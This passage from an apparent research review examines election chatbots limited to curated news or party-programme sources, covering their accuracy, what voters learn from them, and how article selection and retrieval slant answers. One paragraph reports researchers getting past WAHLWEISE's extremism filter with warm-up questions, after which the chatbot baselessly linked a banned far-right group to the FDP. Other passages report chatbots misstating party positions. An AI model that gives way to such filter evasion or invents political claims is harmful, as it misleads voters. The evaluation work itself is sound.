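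Einarsson and colleagues also used a 2024 national survey to examine who reads the news outlets that the web version cited. They could match 153 citations to nine outlets. On average, those outlets' audiences were further right than the Icelandic population, but no more nationalist. The survey data are about readers, so they can't show whether a particular article was slanted. The lean also disappeared in the trusted-domain experiment, which had nearly the same set-up.

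The reviewers' own politics could have affected their flags. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that people might see them as pro-EU. The outlet the reviewers flagged most, the broadcaster Útvarp Saga, opposes EU membership and has a right-leaning, nationalist audience. They flagged none of the 11 citations of the business paper Viðskiptablaðið, whose audience is equally right-leaning but internationalist, so a pro-EU bias remains possible. But a reviewer also flagged an article by the European Movement, a pro-EU group, as not neutral.

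Reviewers judged 84% of the web answers with a flagged source free of hallucinations, compared with 92% of the other web answers, a difference that wasn't significant. They judged only 47% of the answers with a flagged source publishable with minor edits, compared with 81% of the others. Using the archive therefore excluded many sources the publisher might not want to cite, but the study can't show that this made the answers more accurate.

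### Two German tools built on party programmes

Before Germany's federal election in February 2025, two chatbots, Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE, offered voters neutral information based on the parties' election programmes. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) at TU Dortmund University checked the chatbots against the parties' own answers to the Wahl-O-Mat's 38 policy statements. They asked each chatbot 380 questions, covering five parties and all 38 statements in two wordings. One wording offered "neutral" as an option, and the other asked only whether the party agreed or not.

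Wahl.Chat's answers differed from the parties' own in 25% of cases, and WAHLWEISE's differed in 54%. Wahl.Chat gave the opposite position in 5.5% of cases, or about 21 answers. In most of its other mismatches, it gave a neutral answer where the party had taken a side, or the reverse.

One of the opposite answers concerned the Wahl-O-Mat statement that people should still be allowed to install heating systems that run entirely on fossil fuels. The FDP, a pro-business liberal party, agreed with it. Wahl.Chat answered that the party favours climate-friendly heating, openness to different technologies and carbon trading, and that one could infer from this that it might oppose heating with fossil fuels alone.

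The description of the programme may well be grounded, but the conclusion goes beyond it. A party can promote climate-friendly heating without wanting to ban gas boilers, and the statement was about what the law should allow. In German politics, openness to different technologies usually means that the state shouldn't ban any of them, so the passage arguably suggests that the party opposes a ban. When the researchers asked for a yes or no, Wahl.Chat put an incorrect "No" in front of the same cautious explanation, which a reader in a hurry could miss.

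A faithful reply would have described the programme and added that it didn't settle the question. Wahl.Chat sometimes gave that kind of reply. Asked whether the Greens wanted to abolish higher EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars, it once inferred that they were probably against doing so. Two days later, it replied to the same question that its materials contained no explicit position.

The parties respond directly to the Wahl-O-Mat's statements, but their programmes may not mention all of those subjects. When WAHLWEISE reported that it had found no clear position, or refused to answer, Dormuth and colleagues treated the reply as neutral, so it counted as a difference unless the party was neutral too. The 54% includes honest abstentions as well as false answers, so it isn't an error rate.

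Some of WAHLWEISE's answers were plainly wrong, though. It said that the SPD, the chancellor's party at the time, took no clear position on military aid to Ukraine, although the party's programme explicitly supported it. The search may have missed the passage, or the model may have misread it. WAHLWEISE also treated missing information as opposition. Asked whether the CDU/CSU wanted to limit the right to strike in critical infrastructure, it answered no because it had found no sign of this, although the CDU's position in the Wahl-O-Mat was neutral.

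WAHLWEISE's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. For 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, it said the party agreed or was neutral when "neutral" was an option, but said the party disagreed when the question asked only whether it agreed or not; no answer changed in the opposite direction. A party's programme doesn't change with the voter's wording, so for about half of the combinations, at least one of the two answers misstated the party's position.

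A question that demands a choice can produce even worse answers. Dormuth and colleagues tried 54 terms connected with extremism, and WAHLWEISE blocked 43 of them. They got past the filter by first asking about education and digital policy, then asking which party was most likely to share a given group's values. For one banned far-right group, WAHLWEISE named the FDP and claimed that both were liberal and cosmopolitan, which had no basis in the programmes.

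The study can't show whether using the programmes made the answers better or worse, because the researchers didn't ask the same models for the parties' positions without them. They put the statements to ChatGPT and two DeepSeek models, but asked for the models' own opinions. Wahl.Chat also used Perplexity's web search, so some of its errors may have come from outside the programmes. Both tools could also change, and by the week of the election the researchers could no longer reproduce all their results.

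In *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) asked 39 models to name, from memory, 4,788 Wahl-O-Mat positions of 64 parties from four federal elections. The best models got 67% right. GPT-4o, the model behind Wahl.Chat, got 62%, so Wahl.Chat's 75% suggests that the programmes and the web search helped. This comparison is rough, and the memory test was probably harder because it included many tiny parties and elections as far back as 2013. Always answering "agree" would have scored 47.5% on the memory test, about the same as WAHLWEISE's 46% in its own test.

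### The same questions with and without documents

An older experiment on the 2024 European Parliament election comes closer to a fair test of accuracy. Chalkidis (2024), in *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation*, asked the open model Mixtral whether seven European parties agreed with the statements in EU and I, a voting advice application. The model answered the same questions with four kinds of material:

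| Material | Matches with the party's own answer |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7% |
| Web search results | 86.4% |
| Three paragraphs that software retrieved from the party's manifesto | 87.8% |
| An excerpt that experts had chosen for the question | 92.2% |

Accuracy was 1.4 points higher with the manifestos than with the web, a difference of at most about three answers across 30 statements and seven parties. Mixtral did better with the manifesto on the liberal and conservative parties, but worse on the centre-right European People's Party and the European Left.

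Choosing the right passage made more difference than using the manifesto instead of the web. Chalkidis read the paragraphs that the software had retrieved and found that they weren't always relevant. A real chatbot can't match the experts' excerpts, because people had picked each one to show the party's position on that exact statement, and could use a media statement if the party's programme had nothing suitable.

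With the experts' excerpts, Mistral matched the much larger Mixtral at about 91% across all 27 parties in the wider test. Without documents, it was about six points behind. An operator with good passages may therefore be able to use a cheaper model. The newer models that Peters and colleagues tested also scored highly when the passage stated the party's position clearly.

Chalkidis's test can't show the trade-off between errors and unanswered questions. He started each reply for the model to get usable results, so it had to pick an option. A restricted chatbot that could decline to answer might have made fewer errors but also given fewer correct answers.

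A larger comparison, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 models on 6,137 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on fire", or reply that they had too little information. In one version, software added the six summaries most similar to the claim from a collection of more than 24,000 PolitiFact articles, with instructions to judge the claim by the relevant ones.

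| GPT-4o with | Matches with PolitiFact's rating |
|---|---|
| Memory only | 27% |
| Web search | 77% |
| PolitiFact summaries | 86% |
| PolitiFact summaries and web search | 92% |

Accuracy was nine points higher with the curated summaries than with open web search, although the web search versions used a separate variant of GPT-4o. Search didn't help Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 32% of questions correctly from memory, 29% with web search and 84% with the summaries.

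These gains are larger than a newsroom should expect. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's rating, so a model that received the right summary only had to copy the answer, and the search found the right summary for about 97% of the claims. Voters ask many questions that no article answers so directly.

When the right summary was missing, the models often rated the claim anyway, despite the instruction to reply that they lacked information. The right summary was rarely missing, so this hardly affected the totals. In an archive like Evrópuvefur's, where the answer is often missing, the same weakness could produce many more errors.

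### How complete does the article set have to be?

The three direct comparisons seem to disagree about whether a fixed collection beats the web. The table gives the share of all questions that the models answered correctly, so unanswered questions count against them:

| | Open web | Fixed collection | Did the collection contain the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues, GPT-4o | 77% | 86% | Almost always |
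| Chalkidis, Mixtral | 86% | 88% | Not always |
| Einarsson and colleagues, Gemini | About 78% | About 43% | About half the time |

The fixed collection did best where it nearly always contained the answer and worst where it often didn't. This is only a pattern in three results, from studies that used different models and tasks, but it fits what the models did in each test. It suggests that an operator should check how many of its users' questions the articles can answer before measuring how accurate the answers are.

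Completeness doesn't make an answer accurate if the sources are poor. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested fact-checking chatbots designed to lean left or right and found that their accuracy depended partly on which web sources each could use.

The Icelandic figures allow a rough estimate of how complete an archive would have to be to match web search. If Evrópuvefur updated its articles and kept its accuracy of 89%, it would need to answer about 87% of questions to give as many correct answers. It would then make about 10 errors per 100 questions, compared with 14 for web search. Its accuracy might not stay at 89%, however, because the added articles would cover newer and more disputed subjects.

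An operator could also use the archive first and search the web only when the archive version doesn't answer. Of the 179 questions for which both versions were reviewed, web search answered 82 (about 46%) that the archive version didn't. At the accuracy rates above, the combination would give about 82 accurate answers, 12 inaccurate answers and 6 unanswered questions per 100, which is slightly better than web search alone on all three measures.

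The combined chatbot would no longer be restricted to the archive, and readers would need to see which answers came from the web. Software would also have to detect when the archive hadn't produced a usable answer. It could look for the disclaimer, which appeared in 87% of the non-answers. But about half of the acceptable answers had one too, so the software would often search the web unnecessarily.

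## Do people who use restricted chatbots end up better informed?

A chatbot's accurate answers may not leave voters better informed, because voters may ask about only one issue, misread the answers or forget them before election day. To measure what people learn, researchers randomly assign some to use a chatbot and others to use a different source, then compare what the groups know.

### The BallotBot experiment

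*BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher, 2025) tested a chatbot confined to California's official voter guide. In October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,463 California voters and assigned each of them one of three measures on the November ballot: a higher minimum wage, wider local powers to control rents, or tougher penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half got the guide's pages on their measure. The other half got BallotBot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

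Participants then took a five-question quiz with their source open on the same page and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. The answers to two basic questions were on the first page or two of the guide's text, while three in-depth questions required reading further. One of these asked what share of Californians live in places that already have local rent control (a quarter). About a week later, participants took a three-question quiz without either source.

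| | Voter guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Time per basic question | 53 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Highly confident in a wrong in-depth answer | 24.8% | 11.2% |
| Correct a week later, without the source | 66.2% | 65.9% |

The BallotBot column adds the estimated effect of the chatbot to the guide group's average. On in-depth questions, chatbot users got 18% more right. The differences on basic questions and in the later quiz were not statistically significant. Reading the first page of a guide is probably about as easy as asking a chatbot what that page says.

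The 10% time saving on in-depth questions is less certain than the gain in accuracy. In a second analysis, which gave less weight to very slow answers, the saving shrank to about 4% and was no longer significant. Chatbot users took about 17% longer on basic questions in that analysis.

Chatbot users were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. Ash and colleagues take this as a sign that users judged their own performance better, but the share of wrong answers also fell by slightly more than half, from 24.3% to 10.6%. People who make fewer mistakes have fewer chances to be confidently wrong, so this result doesn't show that users became better at recognising their mistakes.

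### What the quiz measured

The quiz tested how well people could find information in the guide. About 35% of the 6,805 messages to BallotBot were quiz questions that participants pasted in word for word. Someone who pastes in a question and picks the option that matches the chatbot's answer may score well without learning much.

Some of the answers marked as correct were also arguments from one side. One question was how the higher minimum wage would affect small businesses and local communities. The correct answer was the supporters' argument that it would benefit local economies, while the opponents' argument that it would hurt small businesses counted as wrong. A high score therefore shows that someone can report what the guide contains, including its disputed claims.

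The quiz also did not test everything participants picked up from the chatbot. In a sample conversation that Ash and colleagues published, a user asks whether lawmakers have considered the risk of job losses. BallotBot answers yes, but supports this only with the opponents' argument and an estimate by the state's Legislative Analyst, neither of which shows what lawmakers considered.

Before seeing either source, participants had written down questions whose answers would help them decide how to vote. These questions are better evidence of what voters want to know than the quiz is, because Ash and colleagues wrote the quiz from the guide. About 73% in each group reported finding an answer to their own question. Chatbot users spent 45 seconds looking, compared with 25 seconds for guide readers. Ash and colleagues interpret the extra time as greater engagement, but typing questions and waiting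 for replies may explain some of it.

BallotBot replied to about 11% of messages by saying that the information wasn't available. The guide may not have covered some of those questions, and for others the search may have missed the right passage.

The chatbot did seem to encourage some people to learn more. At the end of the survey, 11.6% of its users clicked to learn about another ballot measure, compared with 6.8% of guide readers. Participants also named the payment they would want for answering one more question. On average, the chatbot made no difference to this amount. Among people who had seen their quiz score, however, it lowered the amount by 6 cents for those who had known little about the measure and by 12 cents for those without a college education. The second group had only 123 people, so the 12-cent estimate is uncertain.

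### A week later and on election day

The later quiz is a better test of whether people were informed when they voted, because they had to answer from memory. Of the original participants, 1,169 returned for the second survey. On average, the guide group scored 0.3 points higher than the chatbot group. Based on a rough calculation from the published margin of error, the true difference could range from about 4 points in the guide's favour to 3 in the chatbot's.

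Both groups had studied the measure, and there was no third group without a source to compare them with. The two groups may have learned equally much or little, so the result doesn't show that people forgot everything.

People who reopened BallotBot during the week scored 9 points higher on the second quiz than other BallotBot users. Those who reopened the guide wrote better explanations of how they planned to vote, according to a language model that graded them. But people chose whether to go back, and those who reopened BallotBot were older, more often Democrats, and perhaps more interested in politics than those who didn't.

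After the election, Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted, but the estimates for individual measures were imprecise. Chatbot users were 9 percentage points more likely to report voting for the tougher penalties, a difference that could easily be due to chance but could also reflect a real effect.

Some election tools do have lasting effects. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues ran two experiments with a voting advice application during the 2024 British election. Using it durably changed what voters knew about how closely their views matched the parties', and it shifted their party preferences towards the advice they received. Perhaps people remember which party agrees with them more easily than they remember how a ballot measure would affect the state budget.

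### Users' ratings and measured knowledge

During the 2024 campaign, a Stanford team ran a preregistered experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. It compared a restricted chatbot, an AI voter guide that answered from the data of Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site about American elections, with whatever source people would normally use. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, people who used the guide rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. They also reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party than the comparison group did.

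None of these outcomes measures knowledge. Ratings measure satisfaction rather than accuracy, and a stronger intention to vote can come from encouragement as much as from information. The most relevant result is that people who used the guide chose candidates whose positions more closely matched their own policy preferences. This suggests that they learned something useful about the candidates, although some may instead have changed their policy views to fit a candidate they already liked.

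*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports the same experiment, along with a national survey in which many American adults were open to using AI for voter information but worried about accuracy and bias. The Stanford team plans to test voters' knowledge directly with VoteMate, an assistant that uses nonpartisan sources to answer questions about a voter's ballot.

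*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, a German study by Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), also relied on what users reported. Before the 2024 European election, 331 people discussed the parties with a voting advice chatbot, typically for about ten minutes. Participants found it informative, and those with less education were more likely to feel informed. But the study had no comparison group, and its chatbot ran on GPT-4o without supplied documents. The chatbot could have made users feel better informed even if it told them something false about a party.

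The participants weren't typical voters. They leaned left, and about 88% had already used the Wahl-O-Mat, compared with an estimated 37% of eligible Germans.

### Learning where the parties stand

Stronger evidence of learning comes from three experiments by Semra Sevi, Donald Green and Yamil Velez with nearly 2,900 American voters under 35 who identified with no party. Their chatbot discussed each participant's priorities and drew on party platforms, speeches and voter guides. Macdonald (2026) reports that knowledge of the parties' positions improved by about 13 percentage points on issues participants cared about, but only about 4 points on other issues. The chatbot had little effect on which party they preferred or how they planned to vote.

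People mainly learn about what they discuss, as the gap between 13 and 4 points illustrates. A Norvale voter who asks only about bus fares may learn a lot about Reyes's promise and nothing about the candidates' housing plans. Someone reading a printed guide would at least come across the housing section. An operator could offer a short list of other topics after each answer, though voters may ignore it.

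*Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), an earlier version of the study, evaluates the chatbot as a whole, so the gain in knowledge combines the effects of the party documents, the conversation and the focus on each person's priorities.

A chatbot may not be the best way to get people to ask for information. *In pursuit of informed voters* (2026) compared two voting advice applications during the 2024 European elections, one with a chatbot and one with clickable explanations. The 159 participants asked for information more often when they could click, and rated both tools about equally. Clicking takes less effort than thinking of a question, especially for someone who doesn't know what to ask.

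### Chatbots compared with web search

Many voters would never open an official guide, so web search is often the more realistic alternative. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared web search with general chatbots in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. In their main experiment, 1,147 people in the UK researched two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy) using either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model.

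Participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements, on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after using the chatbot or search. Among chatbot users, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. Among search users, the changes were 0.08 and 0.10. Chatbot users also finished slightly sooner, in an average of 18 minutes compared with 20 for search users.

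Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search increased knowledge equally. Their data fit that conclusion but don't rule out a modest difference. They had decided beforehand to treat any difference smaller than 0.05 as negligible, but the plausible range for the difference between the two methods ran from −0.09 to 0.13. For comparison, doing research had an effect of 0.26 in their statistical model.

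Separate experiments tested GPT-4o with instructions to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction measurably changed how much participants believed true or false statements, compared with ordinary GPT-4o.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found a similar pattern in two American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people without any help, but no more than people who used Google. Jaidka and Furniturewala warn in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* that searching through a chatbot can widen gender gaps in political knowledge.

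The British study tested only chatbots that were not restricted to chosen articles, and it showed that they can leave people better informed on heavily covered subjects. Restricting a chatbot to a fixed set of articles may help more with local candidates and recent rule changes, which general chatbots are more likely to get wrong. The study also used older chatbots without web search. Many search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so using a chatbot and using a search engine have become harder to tell apart.

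### A test of the restriction itself

Both groups in the BallotBot experiment had the same guide as their source, so the difference between them shows the effect of asking a chatbot about the guide instead of reading it. It can't show whether people benefited from the chatbot being restricted to that guide.

To test that, researchers would need a group with the same chatbot and the same guide, but with permission to use web search and parametric knowledge as well. Each comparison would then answer a different question:

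| BallotBot compared with | What the difference would show |
|---|---|
| The voter guide | The effect of asking instead of reading |
| The same chatbot with the guide, web search and its own knowledge | The effect of the restriction |
| No source | Whether people learn anything at all |

As in a test of accuracy, the quiz should include questions from outside the guide, such as ones that voters suggest, and count "I don't know" separately from wrong answers. Users of the unrestricted chatbot might know more but also believe more false things, and a single score would hide this.

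Given how much scores varied in BallotBot's second quiz, such a test would need about 1,600 returning participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting difference of 3 points. BallotBot had fewer than 600.

Two planned or current studies partly address this question. The Stanford team intends to compare VoteMate with other tools that voters use, but those tools may differ in their models and design as well as their sources. At the University of Chicago, researchers are comparing CivicChats, a chatbot about ballot measures, with alternatives that aren't chatbots, which tests the effect of the conversation rather than the source restriction. They will measure how well voters understand the measures and justify their positions, according to UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*

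### Do links make readers check?

A link to a news article makes a chatbot's answer easy to check, but it could also make the answer look as if somebody has already checked it. Readers who know and trust the newspaper may then see no reason to open the article, even though the chatbot's account of it could be wrong.

Many of Zhu and colleagues' participants withheld trust partly because the chatbot didn't disclose where its information came from. In a survey described in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 36% of voters trusted information from candidates more than information from AI, and only 14% trusted AI more. Readers might therefore be more willing to believe a chatbot from a newspaper they already trust.

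What people hear about a chatbot can also change how they respond to it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people who were led to see a chatbot as politically biased rated it less persuasive and trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less. A respected newspaper's name may have the opposite effect, but it could put off readers who consider that newspaper biased.

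A standard disclaimer probably does little to make readers more careful. In one experiment in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a disclaimer had no significant effect on trust in AI-generated information, but a stronger advance warning reduced it. Lower trust isn't always better, because readers may also doubt correct answers.

The Philadelphia Inquirer describes one voter who checked some of Claude's links before filling in his ballot, and another who "felt a bit lazy for not doing more" and wasn't sure that everything ChatGPT told him was correct. A few interviews can't show how common either habit is. In the BallotBot experiment, only about 14% of participants reopened their source in the following week, although the researchers sent a reminder with a link. Reopening a guide is different from opening a cited article, but the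 figure suggests that few people do extra research when they aren't paid to.

Counting how often readers open the cited articles doesn't show whether they compared them with the answer. A better test would randomly show or hide the links and the newspaper's name, and include a few answers that the cited articles contradict. Researchers could then see who noticed the errors, and correct them before participants left. They would have to run this with volunteers, not on a public election service.

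Even if few readers check them, links can help a newsroom find errors in stored answers. Suppose 2% of readers open the cited article, and one in ten of those notices a wrong deadline and reports it. The newsroom would receive about one report for every 500 readers, and could correct the stored answer for everyone who asks later. If the chatbot writes a new answer each time, an error that only one reader sees has a 1 in 500 chance of being reported.

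## Who chooses the articles, and how does the choice shape the answers?

Suppose the operator of the Norvale chatbot removes article B, which contains the cost estimate for the fare freeze. A voter asks what to know about Reyes's bus plan, and the chatbot replies that Reyes promises to freeze fares until 2028 and leads Holm in a poll. Every claim is grounded in the remaining articles, and the system prompt may even require neutrality, but the voter no longer learns that the freeze would cost anything.

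The chatbot will truthfully tell a voter that the articles don't give the cost, but only if the voter asks. Otherwise, the voter gets no hint that anything is missing. The result would be the same if no reporter had covered the estimate, so a set of articles can be slanted without bad intent. Even the original three articles lean one way, because none describes Holm's plans.

### One-sided articles, one-sided answers

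In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 210 questions on contested issues. They told Claude Opus 4.8 to use only the documents a search retrieved. They added documents arguing in favour to one version of the collection and documents arguing against to another. Two people checked a sample of the added documents and judged that the sources supported every document in the sample.

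A second model marked each answer +1 if it was in favour, −1 if it was against and 0 if it was neutral. An average of +0.37 therefore means that, of every 100 answers, 37 more were in favour than against. The scores below are for collections in which the added documents made up about 19% of the for-and-against material on each topic:

| What the model received | Documents in favour added | Documents against added |
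|---|---|---|
| The five top search results | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| The same, with an instruction to weigh both sides | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Two documents for, two against and one neutral | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| The balanced documents and the instruction | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Both columns used the same model and questions, so the documents caused the gap in the top row. Models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot shifted in the same directions. Balancing the documents helped much more than asking the model to be fair.

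Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, report a similar drift with papers on Covid treatments, some of which promoted hydroxychloroquine. Their evidence is weaker because they measured how closely the answers resembled the papers in wording and meaning, and an answer drawn from a paper will share some of the paper's vocabulary even if it doesn't adopt the paper's views.

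A balancing rule can only be applied to articles in the collection, so it cannot restore the cost estimate once article B is gone. A rule that requires two articles for and two against also works poorly for an election with six parties, or for a dispute in which one side has its facts wrong.

Balanced documents don't guarantee a balanced answer either. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, gave models 1,907 questions, each with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on the same event. They looked for slanted facts, which are details that only one of the articles used and that could sway a reader. A Norvale example would be an accurate mention, in one report on bus fares, that Reyes once missed a budget meeting.

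Six newer models repeated 35–39% of the neutral facts and 41–66% of the slanted ones, depending on the model and the side, so they evidently weren't filtering out the slant. The side whose slant came through most strongly varied by model. A short neutrality instruction cut the slanted share of one older model's answers from 10% to 7%, but it also cut the share of neutral facts they covered from 54% to 43%. People agreed only moderately on which facts were slanted. The largest newer model had 72 billion parameters, so the best current models may do better.

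### Two fact-checkers with different newspapers

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* tested what happens when people use fact-checking chatbots with politically different sources. The researchers built two on GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning outlets, such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other only right-leaning ones, such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both were also supposed to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible.

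The 705 American participants first rated how much they trusted eight recent political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They rated each headline again after discussing it with a chatbot. In the first experiment, everyone used both chatbots, each for four headlines. In the second, people chose one chatbot after seeing examples of the outlets each one drew on.

| Headlines labelled correctly | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
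|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 90–91% | 85–91% |
| True headlines | 88–91% | 80–86% |

The ranges cover the two experiments. The chatbots could also answer "Unverifiable", so part of the gap on true headlines could come from stories that the right-leaning outlets hadn't covered. The gap can't be attributed to the sources alone, because the system prompts also told each chatbot to reflect left-leaning or right-leaning principles. Access to the same fact-checkers probably narrowed the gap.

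Participants mostly followed the verdict, whichever chatbot gave it. Trust in a headline rose by about one point when the chatbot correctly called it true and fell by about 0.8 points when the chatbot correctly called it false. Wrong verdicts also changed trust, which fell by about a point when the chatbot called a true headline false.

Political distance mattered only when a true headline was far from a participant's own politics. In that case, a correct verdict raised trust in the headline less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant. Liberals and conservatives both became better at telling true headlines from false ones, though conservatives still ended up trusting some of the true headlines less. Readers therefore can't be relied on to discount a chatbot whose sources lean the other way. This helps them when the chatbot is right, but they may be misled when a gap in its sources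 makes it wrong.

### Where the slant gets in

A chatbot restricted to a newspaper's articles can only use what the paper has covered, and small parties usually get little coverage. Suppose a third candidate, Lund, joins the race in Norvale, and the archive has 500 articles on the transport plans of Reyes and Holm but only five on Lund's. If a voter asks who would improve the buses and all 505 articles are equally relevant, there is about a 5% chance that the top five results include at least one about Lund.

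Models have a similar problem with their training data. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a model given German voters' views on the issues advised 29% of them to vote for the AfD, compared with 20% under the researchers' "expert model". It hardly ever recommended the small parties Die Linke and BSW. The researchers suggest this is because these parties' names appear less often in text, but they didn't establish the cause.

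An operator can add every candidate's programme to the supplied articles and reserve a place for each candidate when a question compares them. This is also an editorial decision, because a candidate with 1% support then gets as much room as the front-runner. That seems right for questions about what the candidates propose, but not for questions about who is likely to win.

Even a reputable outlet's opinion pieces can introduce slant. The Icelandic news site Vísir publishes opinion pieces by members of the public in a separate section, and every Vísir page that Einarsson and colleagues' reviewers marked as untrustworthy was one of these pieces. Approving whole outlets is therefore too crude, but excluding all opinion would remove many of the arguments that campaigners make in their own words. An operator could label each piece with its author and type, and let the chatbot use opinion only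 when a voter asks what supporters or opponents argue.

The search can add slant to a balanced collection. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) used about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from the left and the right on each story. They wrote 3,723 pairs of questions that shared a subject and an angle but leaned in different directions. A pair might be "Is a higher minimum wage a fair way to reduce inequality?" and "Would a higher minimum wage unfairly cost people their jobs?" All six search methods returned more articles that shared the question's lean. The same happened with about 2,500 real questions from Reddit.

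Some of this is simply relevance. A Norvale voter who asks whether the freeze will burden taxpayers should get article B, and one who asks whether it will help poorer families should get article A. It becomes a problem if each voter gets only that article. To prevent this, the software could also search with a neutral version of the question and combine the results of both searches. If there are only a few articles, the operator can give the model all of them.

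Search can also favour articles for reasons unrelated to politics. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) describes biases towards passages that are short, mention the relevant information early or repeat the question's wording. A campaign's brief statement could therefore outrank a long analysis that answers the question better.

If the set combines several outlets, their names can influence the model as well. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) had 12 models choose between a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each of 3,855 news events. Swapping only the outlet labels changed which articles the models chose. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and telling them not to be biased did little and sometimes made the preference stronger.

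The models were fairly small, and choosing an article is a different task from writing an answer based on several. Preferring one outlet to another is also sometimes reasonable, since some check their facts more carefully. But an operator who has already approved every outlet probably doesn't want the model to rank them. The operator can hide the outlets' names from the model and have software add them to the citations afterwards. A chatbot that uses only one newspaper's archive doesn't have this problem.

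### Who should keep the list?

Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list "concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains the list". They find this uncomfortable for a public body and note that people disagree about what makes a source trustworthy. A chatbot makes this power harder to see because readers get one answer instead of a page of results to choose from.

Replacing the approved list with open web search would give a search company much of the control over which articles the chatbot uses. According to *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), right-leaning outlets received only 0.3–1.2% of the news citations from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models. No editor published a policy that explains that share, whether or not it is justified.

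One defence of the list is that newspapers already choose what to publish and take responsibility for it. This works fairly well for a newspaper's own chatbot, because readers know whose journalism they are getting and can complain, cancel or read a competitor. But software, not an editor, picks the five passages from the archive that a particular voter gets. Nobody at the newspaper may ever see that selection, so the newspaper has to test how the software chooses before it can take responsibility for the results.

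The defence is weaker for a public service. Iceland's foreign ministry funds Evrópuvefur, and the government proposed the referendum on EU talks. The service is editorially independent and the ministry had no role in the study, but an opponent of EU membership could still reasonably ask who picks the articles and where to appeal. Einarsson and colleagues suggest that independent experts, rather than the institution that answers, could label the sources. This would divide control over the answers, but someone would still have to choose the experts.

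As a second defence, the operator can publish the list. This helps most if the list names individual articles, because readers learn nothing about article B from "we use the Norvale newspaper". Few voters would read such a list, but Holm's campaign would, and it might notice that the cost estimate was gone. The list also has to match the sources the software actually uses. Most of Evrópuvefur's web citations went to sites outside its preferred list, so publishing that list would have misled readers. Readers also can't tell from a list which articles the search tends to select, so the operator should publish how often the chatbot cites articles about each candidate in a fixed set of test questions.

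If users choose the sources instead of the operator, most will probably pick ones they already agree with, and some will get a less accurate chatbot as a result. In the second fact-checking experiment, 89% of liberals picked the chatbot with left-leaning outlets, and 64% of conservatives picked the one with right-leaning outlets. Three quarters of moderates picked the left-leaning one. Participants could choose only between these two chatbots, so the results don't show how many would have preferred a mixed set of sources.

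User choice works better when users add to a fixed set of sources. An operator could include official documents and every candidate's programme for everyone, then let users add newspapers. Someone who distrusts the local paper could leave it out without losing the voting rules or Holm's proposals.

None of these defences fully answers the objection, but together they make the power to choose articles easier to challenge. A newspaper with competitors can reasonably choose its own articles if it publishes the list and tests the search. A public voter service also needs written rules for what goes in, material from every candidate, and someone outside the service who can order it to add a missing article.

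### Keeping the set current and describing it

Someone has to be responsible for the article set after launch. Evrópuvefur's old archive holds 742 answers by 87 contributors. With that many authors, everyone may assume that someone else is checking the articles, so each one needs a named editor and a next review date.

Removing an article that newer events have superseded is the simplest fix, but it can lose useful history. Once Norvale has voted, article C can't show who is ahead, but the chatbot can still use it to answer questions about what the polls said. The operator can move such articles to a separate historical set that the software searches only when a question is about the past. The operator should completely remove an article with a false claim that nobody can correct.

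Updating the article collection can also slant the answers. If staff remove Reyes's abandoned promises but keep Holm's, Holm will seem to promise more. Staff should apply the same rule to every candidate on the same day.

After correcting an article and updating the search index, an editor should ask the chatbot the question that the old version answered incorrectly, in several wordings. Software can raise an alert if the number of articles in the index differs from the number in the archive, or if no new articles arrive for a day. Rappler's several weeks of missing stories would have met the second condition.

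Users also need to know what the set covers before they rely on it. For Norvale, a notice beside the question box could read:

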